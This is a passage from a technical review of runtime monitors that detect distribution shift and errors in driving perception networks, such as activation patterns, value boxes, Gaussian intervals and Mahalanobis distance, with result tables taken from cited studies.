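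For larger layers, the 2018 method monitors only the neurons that most affect the decision. It computes the gradient $\partial n_c / \partial n_i$, which measures how much the output for class $c$ changes when neuron $i$ changes slightly, and keeps the neurons with a large absolute gradient. If the layer feeds directly into the output, this gradient is usually the weight connecting the two neurons. Unmonitored neurons can take any value without causing a warning. This makes sense for predicting errors, but the method may miss a distribution shift such as a change in lighting, which might appear mainly in neurons that matter little for the predicted class.

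### The 2018 experiments

The first test used MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, and the monitor watched all 40 neurons of the last layer before the output. The first two columns of results below come from Cheng and colleagues. The last column, the share of errors caught, is calculated from them by multiplying the share of images flagged by the share of flagged images that were misclassified, then dividing by the error rate. For γ = 0, that is 0.0766 × 0.1070 / 0.0119, or about 0.69.

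| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

The network gets 119 of 10,000 images wrong. At γ = 0, the monitor flags 766 images and catches 82 of the errors. At γ = 2, it flags only 60 images and catches 19 errors. Flagging 60 images at random would catch fewer than one on average, so new patterns carry information about errors. Raising γ from 0 to 2 increases the share of flagged images that are errors from about 11% to 32%, but the monitor then misses 100 of the 119 errors. The experiments don't compare the monitor with any other score, so they don't show whether the patterns predict errors better than the network's own confidence.

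The second test used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes of sign. The network's error rate was 3.27%. The team built a monitor only for the stop sign, using 25% of the 84 neurons in the layer.

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The share of errors caught can't be calculated, because the error rate covers all 43 classes and the monitor covers one. The sample also seems to have been small, since all eight percentages match a set of 240 images, with 79, 36, 17 and 11 flagged and 8, 7, 7 and 6 of those misclassified. If those counts are right, the 54.54% means six images out of eleven. The trend is still encouraging, because raising γ from 0 to 3 would have removed 66 false warnings but missed two more errors.

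Neither test included shifted images, so for a shift monitor, every flagged image in these tables is a false alarm, including the misclassified ones. The tables don't show how often the monitor would detect fog or an unknown object.

### What a warning proves

Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" that any pattern their monitor finds outside the comfort zone is new, because the zone contains every stored pattern. They argue that this makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one, since real roads will probably differ from any test set, which undermines claims about probabilities.

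A warning proves only that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within γ bits of the flagged image's pattern. The output may still be correct, as it was for 68% of the flagged images on MNIST at γ = 2. The image may not be new either, because the monitor doesn't store patterns from misclassified training images, so one of those images could cause a warning.

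A missing warning does not prove that the network's output is correct or that the input resembles the training data. At γ = 2, the monitor gave no warning for 84% of the MNIST errors. The comfort zone also includes patterns that no training image produced, and very different images can share a pattern. For example, a neuron's output can rise from 0.1 to 50 without changing its bit. Min-max monitors are designed to catch this by recording each neuron's range.

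Small changes can cause the opposite problem, a false alarm, by flipping a neuron's bit when its output is close to zero. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested activation monitors on a laboratory race track and found that they could raise false alarms. He considers a false alarm rate of 1% too high for automated driving, and proposes monitors that provably tolerate small perturbations.

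A guarantee of this kind is also easy to get. A monitor that stored the training images and warned about any other image would have it too, but would warn on every frame of every drive. Safety depends on how often new patterns coincide with danger, which is again a statistical question. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, acknowledge that activation monitors check correctness only indirectly, since nobody can write an exact specification for camera perception. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* is more critical, calling rules about neuron values opaque and uninformative for system safety.

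### The front-car case study and later projects

In the 2018 paper, Cheng and colleagues also state that they tried the monitor on a highway-piloting system that identifies the car ahead. One component detects vehicles, another detects lanes, and a neural network then selects the front car or reports that there is none. They describe the system's architecture but don't report the share of inputs flagged, the error rate or the choice of γ.

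*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes the network's input as up to ten vehicle boxes plus lane information, so the network never receives the camera image. A monitor on this network could detect an unusual arrangement of boxes, but it could detect fog only if the fog changed the boxes. Even then, if the fog hid a car from the vehicle detector, the remaining boxes might look like an ordinary road with less traffic. The paper uses the network to demonstrate formal verification, and it too gives no monitoring results.

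Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) describe two later projects in *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*. The first classified retinal photographs. A few images produced activation patterns that were missing from the training data, but the network classified all of them with at least 92% confidence, so the confidence scores did not show that these images were unusual. The paper doesn't report whether those classifications were wrong. The second project detected pedestrians and stopped vehicles in road tunnels. The team left out runtime monitoring there because human operators already checked the results.

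### Applying the method to detectors

Unlike these classifiers, a driving detector has layers that are grids. It also has no single predicted class under which to look up a pattern, because a frame usually contains many objects.

The 2018 paper suggests treating a convolutional layer, whose output is a grid, as an ordinary layer with many missing connections. That would produce millions of bits per frame. In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) instead reduce each channel to one number. They found that the maximum over all positions works better than the average. With the maximum, zero is a poor threshold because most channels are likely to be active somewhere in a busy scene, so they use a percentile and count only the more strongly activated channels as 1.

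They also drop the decision diagrams, which they consider unscalable for modern networks. Their monitor stores the training patterns directly and scores a new pattern by its Hamming distance to the nearest stored one. A graphics processor can compare the new pattern with all of them in parallel, and the whole procedure took 8 to 15 milliseconds per image. At 2,048 bits each, the patterns from 20,000 training frames take up only about 5 megabytes.

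Olber and colleagues tested this on 308 combinations of seven small-image datasets, none of them from driving. With the network VGG-16, the average AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.884 for the best rival. With ResNet-50 it was 0.857, almost the same as the best rival's 0.856. Results differed widely within these averages. For VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the patterns scored 0.836, while ODIN, a confidence-based method, scored 0.915. The team also used out-of-distribution images to choose layers and thresholds. These came from different datasets than the test images, but driving engineers would still need some examples of shift to follow the same procedure.

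One of two possible solutions to the lack of a single class is to record a pattern for each predicted box, as Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023) do in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns*. They trained three detectors on four of the ten BDD100K classes, then tried to use the patterns to separate boxes around known objects from boxes around the other six classes. The AUROC was 0.65 to 0.70, slightly better than the 0.60 to 0.66 they got from the detectors' own confidence scores. This method detects individual unknown objects but does not score the whole frame.

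A whole-frame monitor can instead keep one set of patterns for all training frames and use the distance from a new frame's pattern to the nearest stored one as its shift score. Designers then need a replacement for the "correctly classified" criterion, for instance storing only frames in which the detector missed nothing. They also have to reconsider using a late layer, at least for lidar, where Yatbaz and colleagues got better results from earlier layers.

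Storing too few patterns can make the monitor impractical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Activation Pattern Monitoring and Uncertainty Characterisation in Image Classification*, keep one central pattern per class, which holds the more common bit at each position. Their system accepts outputs whose activation patterns are close to the central pattern, rejects those whose patterns are distant and refers the rest to a human. It referred 39% of the test cases with Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs and 37% on MNIST, although the MNIST network was wrong on only 1.19% of the images.

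### Networks without ReLU and later variants

Many newer networks use smoother functions than ReLU, so zero no longer separates active neurons from inactive ones. But the method only needs some threshold for each neuron. Cheng suggests recording either whether the neuron's value is positive or whether it is above its average over the training data. The average also works for neurons that are nearly always positive, whose bit would almost never change if it recorded the sign.

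He also proposes using two bits per neuron, which divide its values into four intervals labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. This keeps more information, but the Hamming distance no longer reflects how far apart the intervals are, as Cheng and colleagues point out in their 2023 tutorial. Moving up one interval from 01 to 10 changes two bits, while moving up two intervals from 00 to 10 changes only one.

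Another variant in the tutorial monitors only neurons whose values before ReLU are always above zero, or always below it, for a class's training images. It stores a bound for each neuron, set to limit the influence of wrong predictions, and warns when too many neurons cross their bounds. It ignores neurons that switch on and off in ordinary images because they would add to the Hamming distance without indicating anything unusual.

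*Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) replaces each neuron's on/off bit with a continuous value that combines the neuron's output with its influence on the network's decision. An input scores as unfamiliar if it produces values that were rare in training. The method separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs well on general image collections, but those tests included no driving scenes.

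## Bounding neuron values with boxes and intervals

A min-max monitor catches the extreme activations that an on-off bit hides, because it stores the lowest and highest value that each neuron reached on the training data. Cheng and colleagues, in their 2023 tutorial, define the limits for neuron $j$ as

$$m_j = \min_{x \in D} f_j(x) - \delta, \qquad M_j = \max_{x \in D} f_j(x) + \delta$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $f_j(x)$ is the neuron's value for input $x$, and $\delta$ is a small safety margin. The monitor warns if any neuron's value leaves its range. A whole-frame monitor can use channel averages as neuron values, so 2,048 channels need only 4,096 stored numbers.

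Two teams independently proposed this idea at about the same time. One wanted to prove that a network never produces an unsafe output, which is too hard to do for every possible image. Engineers can instead prove that the last few layers give safe outputs for all values within the stored ranges. The monitor then checks each frame's values against those ranges while the car is driving, because the proof covers only frames whose values fall within them.

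A min-max monitor never raises an alarm on its training frames, but it can on new ordinary frames. Suppose $N$ training frames and one new frame are independent draws from the same distribution. For any one neuron, the new frame has a $1/(N+1)$ chance of producing the highest value and the same chance of producing the lowest. With $d$ neurons and no margin added to the ranges, the new frame falls outside $2d/(N+1)$ ranges on average. For 2,048 channels and 20,000 frames, that is about 0.2, so up to about 20% of ordinary frames could cause a false alarm. The rate is lower if a few odd frames fall outside many ranges at once. It is higher if the training frames come from video, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

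### One large box or several small ones

The ranges of two neurons form a rectangle, and those of many neurons form a box with one dimension per neuron. A single box can contain a lot of space that is far from the activations of any training frame.

Suppose one channel responds to building fronts and another to open road. On city streets, the first channel is between 6 and 8 and the second between 1 and 3. On motorways, these ranges are swapped. One box around all the training frames therefore runs from 1 to 8 for both channels. If fog weakens both responses and a frame produces (2, 2), this box accepts it, even though the two channels were never both low in training. On-off patterns with a threshold of zero would also miss it, since both channels are always positive. Two smaller boxes, one for city frames and one for motorway frames, would both reject it.

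Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build such boxes for image classifiers:

1. For each class, collect one layer's values for all the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Group these vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres. Increase k until another cluster barely reduces the distances to the centres.
3. Store the tightest box around each cluster.

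The monitor accepts a new image if the image's vector lies in at least one box of the predicted class. If it monitors several layers, the image must pass this check at every layer. The monitor accepts or rejects each image as a whole, but each image shows only one object.

Henzinger and colleagues trained small networks on some classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset, and used the remaining classes as novel inputs. On MNIST, a box monitor covering four layers checked 10,000 images in about 2 seconds on a laptop. A monitor that stored on-off patterns in a decision diagram took 17 seconds for one layer, and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. The box monitor took longer to build, with 159 seconds for clustering the MNIST data and another 8 for creating the boxes, compared with 48 seconds for the on-off monitor.

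Smaller boxes also need more data. If 20,000 frames split evenly into ten clusters, each box is built from 2,000 frames, and the average number of broken ranges in the earlier calculation rises from 0.2 to about 2. The traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters there and enlarged every box by 10%. In another test, they added the known-class test images to the data used to build the boxes. Detection often barely changed. False warnings disappeared, but this was inevitable because a box monitor never rejects an image it was built from.

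#### Storing combinations of intervals

The two-bit codes that Cheng proposed in 2020 can also reject the foggy frame without clustering. Suppose the cut points for both channels are 0.5, 4.5 and 8.5. City frames then have the codes 10 and 01 for the first and second channels, and motorway frames have 01 and 10. The foggy frame has 01 for both, a combination the monitor never stored. A value of 50 gets the code 11, which is also new.

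A min-max monitor is a special case of this scheme, with the lowest cut point at minus infinity and the other two at the neuron's minimum and maximum. The scheme's drawback is that ordinary frames are even more likely to produce a new pattern, because forty neurons have about 10²⁴ possible two-bit patterns, compared with 10¹² on-off patterns.

### Turning the box check into a score

A plain box check only accepts or rejects a point, so it has no threshold to adjust and can't produce a meaningful AUROC. Henzinger and colleagues therefore measure how much a box would have to grow to include a rejected point. With five known MNIST classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false warnings, although they chose the 9% after seeing the results.

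Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count the broken limits instead. They do this for every box and keep the smallest count:

$$s(x) = \min_{b}\; \#\{\, j : f_j(x) < L_{b,j} \ \text{or}\ f_j(x) > U_{b,j} \,\}$$

Here $L_{b,j}$ and $U_{b,j}$ are the lower and upper limits of box $b$ for value $j$. The foggy frame at (2, 2) is outside one limit of each box, so it scores 1. A frame at (5.9, 2) also scores 1, although it is only 0.1 outside the city box. A second version of the score adds up how far the values fall outside the limits, which gives 4 for the foggy frame and 0.1 for the other.

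Yahiaoui and colleagues' method also suits layers that output grids, where it records each channel's lowest value, highest value and fraction of active positions. They tested it on image classification, not on driving data. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, using only the layer before the output gave an AUROC of 0.835 for detecting very different images, such as digits and textures. Adding the last three convolutional layers raised this to 0.900. For photographs of similar kinds but other classes, adding those layers lowered AUROC from 0.796 to 0.771. If this carries over to driving, a monitor for fog and darkness should include earlier layers, but a monitor for unfamiliar kinds of object may do better without them.

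Before building the boxes, Yahiaoui and colleagues scale the lists of minimum and maximum values to length 1. They acknowledge that this makes the monitor less sensitive to shifts that mainly change the strength of the activations. This could be a problem for a driving monitor, because fog that weakened every channel by the same proportion would leave the scaled lists unchanged.

### Gaussian intervals

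A minimum and a maximum each depend on a single training image, so one freak image can stretch a range permanently. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, use the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each neuron's values to set narrower limits:

$$[\,\mu_j - k\sigma_j,\ \mu_j + k\sigma_j\,], \qquad k \approx 2$$

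If the values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 95% of them fall inside this interval. In an ordinary frame, about 100 of 2,048 neurons would therefore fall outside their intervals, so warning whenever a single neuron does would cause false alarms. Instead, the monitor counts the neurons whose values are inside their intervals and warns if there are too few.

The Gaussian assumption is only approximate, and some of Hashemi and colleagues' histograms clearly depart from it. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only that at least 75% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The Gaussian assumption matters less if engineers use ordinary frames to set the number of required votes, because they then measure how many neurons fall outside their intervals.

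Hashemi and colleagues compared their monitor to the clustered-box monitor, using the same four datasets and network designs as Henzinger's team. They adjusted the votes so that both monitors had similar false alarm rates. Detection was mostly comparable or better with Gaussian intervals, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. They also tested the four fully connected hidden layers of the MNIST network separately. Monitoring only the first layer caught 44.6% of unfamiliar digits, monitoring only the last caught 73.5%, and monitoring all four together caught 80.0%. This monitor, too, judges a single classified image, using the intervals for its predicted class.

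#### Whole driving frames with PolyYolo

*Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) adapts the monitor to street scenes by using one interval per neuron for all frames, instead of separate intervals for each class. The shift score is the share of neurons whose values fall outside their intervals, so it describes the whole frame rather than a single detection.

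They monitored PolyYolo, an object detector trained on Cityscapes. They computed the intervals from 500 training images and used another 100 Cityscapes images for calibration. The monitor raised an alarm if no more than 5% of the calibration images scored as high as the new frame. They tested it on each of the last two hidden layers. One rescales the values (batch normalization), and the other multiplies negative values by 0.01 (leaky ReLU). The table gives the number of alarms per 100 frames.

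| Test frames | Leaky ReLU layer | Batch normalization layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, unchanged | 3 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| Black and white speckles, both strengths | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial attack, weakest | 65 | 61 |
| Adversarial attack, medium | 92 | 89 |
| Adversarial attack, strongest | 100 | 100 |
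| KITTI | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2, Audi's driving dataset | 100 | 100 |

The perfect scores on KITTI and A2D2 are less impressive because they may be partly due to a change of camera. KITTI's streets are German, like most of those in Cityscapes, so they should look somewhat familiar, but the images come from a different camera. The monitor keeps separate intervals for neurons at different image positions, so a change in the camera's view or the image's shape could push many neurons out of range. Separating the effect of the scene from that of the camera would require frames with real fog, rain or darkness from the Cityscapes cameras, which the test doesn't include.

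The monitor clearly fails on the weakest noise. Hashemi and colleagues report that this noise caused a large drop in PolyYolo's detections, yet the monitor flagged only 7 to 9 of 100 frames, hardly more than without noise. They consider this less critical because the detector still found large objects, but the small objects it missed could include a pedestrian further down the road. The false alarm rates are also uncertain, since three alarms in 100 frames are consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 8%.

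#### Gaussian intervals inside clusters

A set of Gaussian intervals still forms a single box, so it can accept the foggy frame in the two-channel example. To avoid this, in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) cluster the vectors first and calculate the intervals within each cluster. The neurons then vote using the intervals of the clusters nearest to the new input.

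They tested this on two small classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs, with a single verdict per image. They wanted to catch wrong outputs, so they excluded shifted images that the network still classified correctly. They set every monitor to accept 90% of the correctly classified ordinary images. The table shows the percentage of wrong outputs that each monitor caught. The first and third monitors read the last hidden layer before ReLU is applied, while the 2021 version reads the second-to-last hidden layer after ReLU.

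| Misclassified images | No clusters | 2021 version | Three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 5.2 | 10.8 | 21.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 3.4 | 7.8 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR-10, changed lighting | 9.1 | 15.8 | 24.6 |
| Traffic signs, unchanged | 21.7 | 41.1 | 49.9 |
| Traffic signs, changed lighting | 46.3 | 50.7 | 65.5 |

A monitor that raised an alarm on a random 10% of images would catch about 10% of the errors. On unchanged CIFAR-10 images, the version without clusters catches a smaller share. The clustered version catches about twice as many errors as random alarms would, but still misses almost four out of five. A Gaussian model that also records how the neurons vary together caught 24.2% of the same errors without any clusters.

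They also found that keeping only the most influential quarter of the neurons reduced detection on unchanged CIFAR-10 images only slightly, from 21.7% to 19.6%. Reading the last hidden layer after ReLU instead of before it reduced detection to 1.6%, even with the best number of clusters. ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so the monitor can't distinguish a mildly negative value from an extremely negative one.

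### Ranges that allow for small changes

The margin $\delta$ in a min-max monitor is the same for every neuron, although some neurons respond much more strongly than others to slight changes in the image. Cheng's robust monitor calculates a suitable margin for each neuron. Engineers choose a starting layer, which can be the image itself, and a maximum change $\Delta$. For each training image, they let every value at that layer vary by up to $\Delta$ and calculate how much each monitored neuron's value could change.

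The calculation uses interval bound propagation, which passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network instead of a single number. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a = 3, b = 1 and each can vary by Δ = 0.1. Its normal value is 5, its lowest possible value is 2 × 2.9 − 1.1 = 4.7, and its highest is 2 × 3.1 − 0.9 = 5.3. The monitor stores the range from 4.7 to 5.3, and its final limits for the neuron are the lowest and highest values in any such range across the training data.

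Cheng applies the same method to on-off patterns. The monitor stores a 1 if a neuron's range lies entirely above its threshold and a 0 if it lies entirely below. If the range crosses the threshold, the monitor accepts both values. With two-bit codes, it accepts the code of every interval that the range touches.

#### What the guarantee covers

Cheng proves that if the robust monitor warns about an input $x$, no training input $x'$ is close to it:

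$$\max_j\, |g_j(x) - g_j(x')| > \Delta \quad \text{for every training input } x'$$

Here $g_j$ is the $j$-th value at the starting layer. An image that differs from some training image by at most $\Delta$ in each of these values cannot cause a false alarm.

Very few real frames are that close to a training frame. If the starting layer is the image, moving a parked car by half a metre changes many pixels by far more than a small $\Delta$, so the guarantee no longer applies. It covers slight sensor noise or a tiny change in brightness, but not an ordinary street that the training data lacks. It also doesn't mean that the monitor will catch anything. The robust min-max box always contains the box built from the same training data with no margin, so adding the margin can only remove warnings, some of which may be correct.

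Increasing $\Delta$ covers more frames but soon makes the ranges too wide, partly because interval bound propagation overestimates them. Suppose one layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next adds the two results. The sum is 2a, so if a and b can each change by up to $\Delta$ = 0.1, it can change by at most 0.2. But the method treats the two intermediate results as independent, each changing by up to 0.2, and so allows a change of 0.4. These overestimates can build up from layer to layer. Cheng mentions zonotopes and star sets, shapes that preserve some of these dependencies, as alternatives, but used simple intervals in his own tests.

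#### The race-track test

Cheng tested the monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle to follow. The monitor evaluated each image as a whole. His team created conditions missing from the training data, including darkness, a construction site and ice on the track.

The best standard monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of the images from normal conditions. The robust version reduced this to 0.125%, with roughly the same detection rate for the new conditions. This is encouraging because the wider ranges could easily have made the monitor miss those conditions. But Cheng describes the evaluation as preliminary and does not report the detection rates or the number of images. Dark images on a small indoor track may also be much easier to detect than dusk on a real road.

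He adds that some monitors with no false alarms were of little use because they raised only a few warnings. A false alarm rate is therefore useful only alongside a detection rate measured at the same threshold.

### Box monitors on newer detectors

Recent work on detectors mostly puts the boxes around features of individual objects. *BAM* (2024) applies clustered boxes to the features that Faster R-CNN extracts for each image region, so it scores each detection separately. Its main appeal is that it doesn't require engineers to change the detector's architecture and train it with a complicated loss function, as many rival methods do. A follow-up by He, Wu and colleagues, accepted at a robotics conference in 2025, addresses hallucinated objects in YOLO detectors. According to AlphaNeural's *m hood* model card, a longer version extends the work to Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, a transformer-based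 detector.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, published in April 2026, uses boxes in a system that finds runways for landing aircraft. The detector is a small YOLOv5 network trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. For every predicted runway, the monitor compares the network's last values before the final output with boxes built from correct detections. Like the detector's confidence, this check can't be applied to runways that the detector misses.

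The paper also argues against using any internal signal as evidence of shift. Activations depend on both the image and the network, so an alarm may mean that the image is unusual or that the network has misprocessed a familiar one. To detect shift, it instead measures four properties of the image itself (brightness, saturation, entropy and edge density) and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. This avoids the ambiguity and would probably catch darkness or heavy blur. But images of a foreign city in good light could have ordinary values for all four, so a monitor would need richer features to detect that shift.

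## Measuring distance in the driving network's own features

Boxes and intervals check each channel of a feature vector separately, so they can accept a frame whose values are all ordinary but never occurred together in training. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how channels vary together. It measures how far a feature vector $f$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of the training vectors, relative to how much the training vectors vary in that direction:

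$$d^2(f) = (f-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds each channel's variance on its diagonal. The other entries describe how strongly each pair of channels rises and falls together.

Suppose two unrelated channels have mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four.

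Suppose both channels have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise together. The squared distance is about 1.05 for the point (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1). A box monitor would accept both points, because each value is one standard deviation from its mean.

### The original score for image classifiers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a score for image classifiers. They compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ but only one covariance matrix, which all classes share. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

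$$s(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The score assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. If they do, the class probabilities have the same mathematical form as those an ordinary classifier's output layer produces. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since a classifier can have that output layer without Gaussian features.

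Lee and colleagues tested the score on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as the shifted data. They set each threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images.

| Score | House numbers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Distance alone | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| Distance, adjusted image | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| Distance, several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
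| Distance, both additions | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The plain distance did worse than ODIN, and two additions made up the difference. One changes the image slightly to reduce its distance before scoring it, which requires a backward pass through the network for every frame. The other computes distances at several layers and adds them with learned weights.

Early layers often separated the shifted images better than the last layer did. But *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), a study that includes surgical images, points out that the learned weights may suit only the kind of shift that engineers used to learn them. Weights learned from foggy frames could work poorly in a new country. A plain average of the layers' scores needs no examples of shift, but engineers should first put the scores on a common scale, because the squared distance of an ordinary frame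 is typically about 256 for a layer with 256 channels and 2,048 for one with 2,048.

### From many objects to one frame score

Since a street scene has no single class, a frame monitor can average the features over all positions and measure one distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training frames. Alternatively, it can measure a distance at every position and average the distances.

The order makes a large difference. Suppose that in ordinary driving, a channel's values at single positions have mean 0 and variance 1, and its frame average has a standard deviation of 0.1 across frames.

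| Frame | Squared distance of the average | Average of the squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ordinary frame | 1 | 1 |
| Fog adds 0.5 at every position | 26 | 1.25 |
| Half the positions at 3, half at −3 | 0 | 9 |

Averaging features before measuring distance is much more sensitive to a weak change across the whole frame, but it misses changes that cancel out in the average. *AP-OOD* (2026) demonstrates this failure for text, using familiar and unfamiliar sequences that have the same average.

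Averaging distances doesn't solve the problem of small objects. If a strange object covers four of 2,048 positions and each has a squared distance of 100, the frame average rises only from 1 to about 1.19. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compares other ways of turning pixel scores into an image score, including the highest average in any patch and the average of the highest-scoring pixels. Its pixel scores measure the network's uncertainty, not distance, but the arithmetic is the same.

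Averaging only the pixel scores above a fixed threshold can lower the image score even when every pixel's score gets worse (higher). With a threshold of 0.5, two pixels at 0.8 and 0.4 give an image score of 0.8, because only the first counts. If both rise by 0.15, both count, and the image score falls to 0.75.

Guarino and colleagues found no method that was best on all ten of their datasets. In their street-scene test, they trained a network on images from a video game and used Cityscapes images as the shifted data. More of the uncertainty lay along edges in the Cityscapes images than in the game images, where much of it was concentrated in a few areas, such as the front of the camera car.

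### Whole-frame results with Cityscapes as the training data

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, tested both orders on driving frames, averaging before scoring and scoring before averaging. They trained two segmentation networks, U3HS and P2F, on Cityscapes. They averaged each channel of U3HS's encoder features over the frame, then scored the result by its distance to the 50th-nearest training frame or by its density under a mixture of Gaussians. They also averaged each network's pixel uncertainty over the frame. The table shows AUROC.

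| Shifted frames | 50th-nearest frame | Gaussian mixture | Mean uncertainty, U3HS | Mean uncertainty, P2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Driving Dataset | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.095 | 0.702 |
| A2D2 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.370 | 0.185 |
| ACDC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.295 | 0.449 |
| Cityscapes with added rain | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.446 | 0.497 |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 0.851 | 0.845 | 0.502 | 0.660 |

Averaged features clearly detected the shift better than uncertainty did. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the poor uncertainty results partly to averaging, which hides spatial patterns. But lost information alone would push AUROC towards 0.5, and U3HS scored 0.095, which means its uncertainty was, on average, lower for Indian roads than for the German streets it was trained for.

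The first three rows have the same weakness as the PolyYolo test, because the shifted frames come from different cameras. The rain and fog sets are the fairer test because they add synthetic weather to Cityscapes images, so the camera stays the same. The monitor still did very well on rain.

Schmidt and colleagues also added fog to Lost and Found images, and the result depended on how thick the fog was. The visibility figures below follow from the fog densities they used.

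| Visibility | AUROC, Cityscapes | AUROC, Lost and Found | P2F's mean intersection over union on foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 m | 0.678 | 0.605 | 75.8% |
| About 300 m | 0.872 | 0.703 | 73.6% |
| About 150 m | 0.985 | 0.882 | 68.5% |

They argue that failing to detect light fog matters less because light fog barely affects the network. The figures are consistent with this, although three fog levels are too few to establish a general relationship. The lower AUROCs on Lost and Found suggest that a monitor may do worse on datasets other than the one it was built on.

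Schmidt and colleagues also simulated a sensor fault by painting a white box on the image. The monitor did not reliably detect boxes covering less than 0.7% of the image, but it detected every box covering more than about 12%. This agrees with the arithmetic for small objects.

### Rejecting pixels by distance

*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed driving study of the Mahalanobis distance, which it uses to score individual pixels. The researchers tested three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet, DeepLab with a ResNet-101 backbone and DeepLab with the smaller MobileNet-v2. The test datasets were Cityscapes, KITTI-360 (a newer dataset from Karlsruhe), A2D2 and BDD100K.

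The method doesn't use hidden features. For each pixel, it takes the network's 19 outputs, one per class:

1. For each class, collect up to a million correctly classified training pixels, with at most 10,000 from any one image.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of their output vectors, separately for each class.
3. For a new pixel, measure the distance to the distribution of the class that the network predicts.
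4. Reject the pixel if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Henriksson and colleagues define risk as 1 minus the intersection over union, and coverage as the share of labelled pixels that keep a prediction. Their example safety requirement is a risk of at most 15% with at least 50% coverage. In the table, "risk" is the risk before any rejection, and "kept" is the coverage left after rejection has lowered the risk to 15%. All figures are percentages.

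| Test images | PSPNet risk | PSPNet kept | MobileNet risk | MobileNet kept | ResNet risk | ResNet kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 17.5 | 99.2 | 20.0 | 98.2 | 19.1 | 98.7 |
| KITTI-360 training | 25.6 | 94.6 | 28.3 | 62.2 | 23.9 | 98.3 |
| KITTI-360 validation | 27.2 | 86.2 | 29.1 | 46.4 | 25.3 | 93.5 |
| A2D2 | 40.6 | 0.3 | 47.2 | 0.0 | 31.2 | 42.7 |
| BDD100K, US | 53.1 | 0.1 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 42.6 | 0.6 |
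| BDD100K, Israel | 54.9 | 0.2 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 0.1 |

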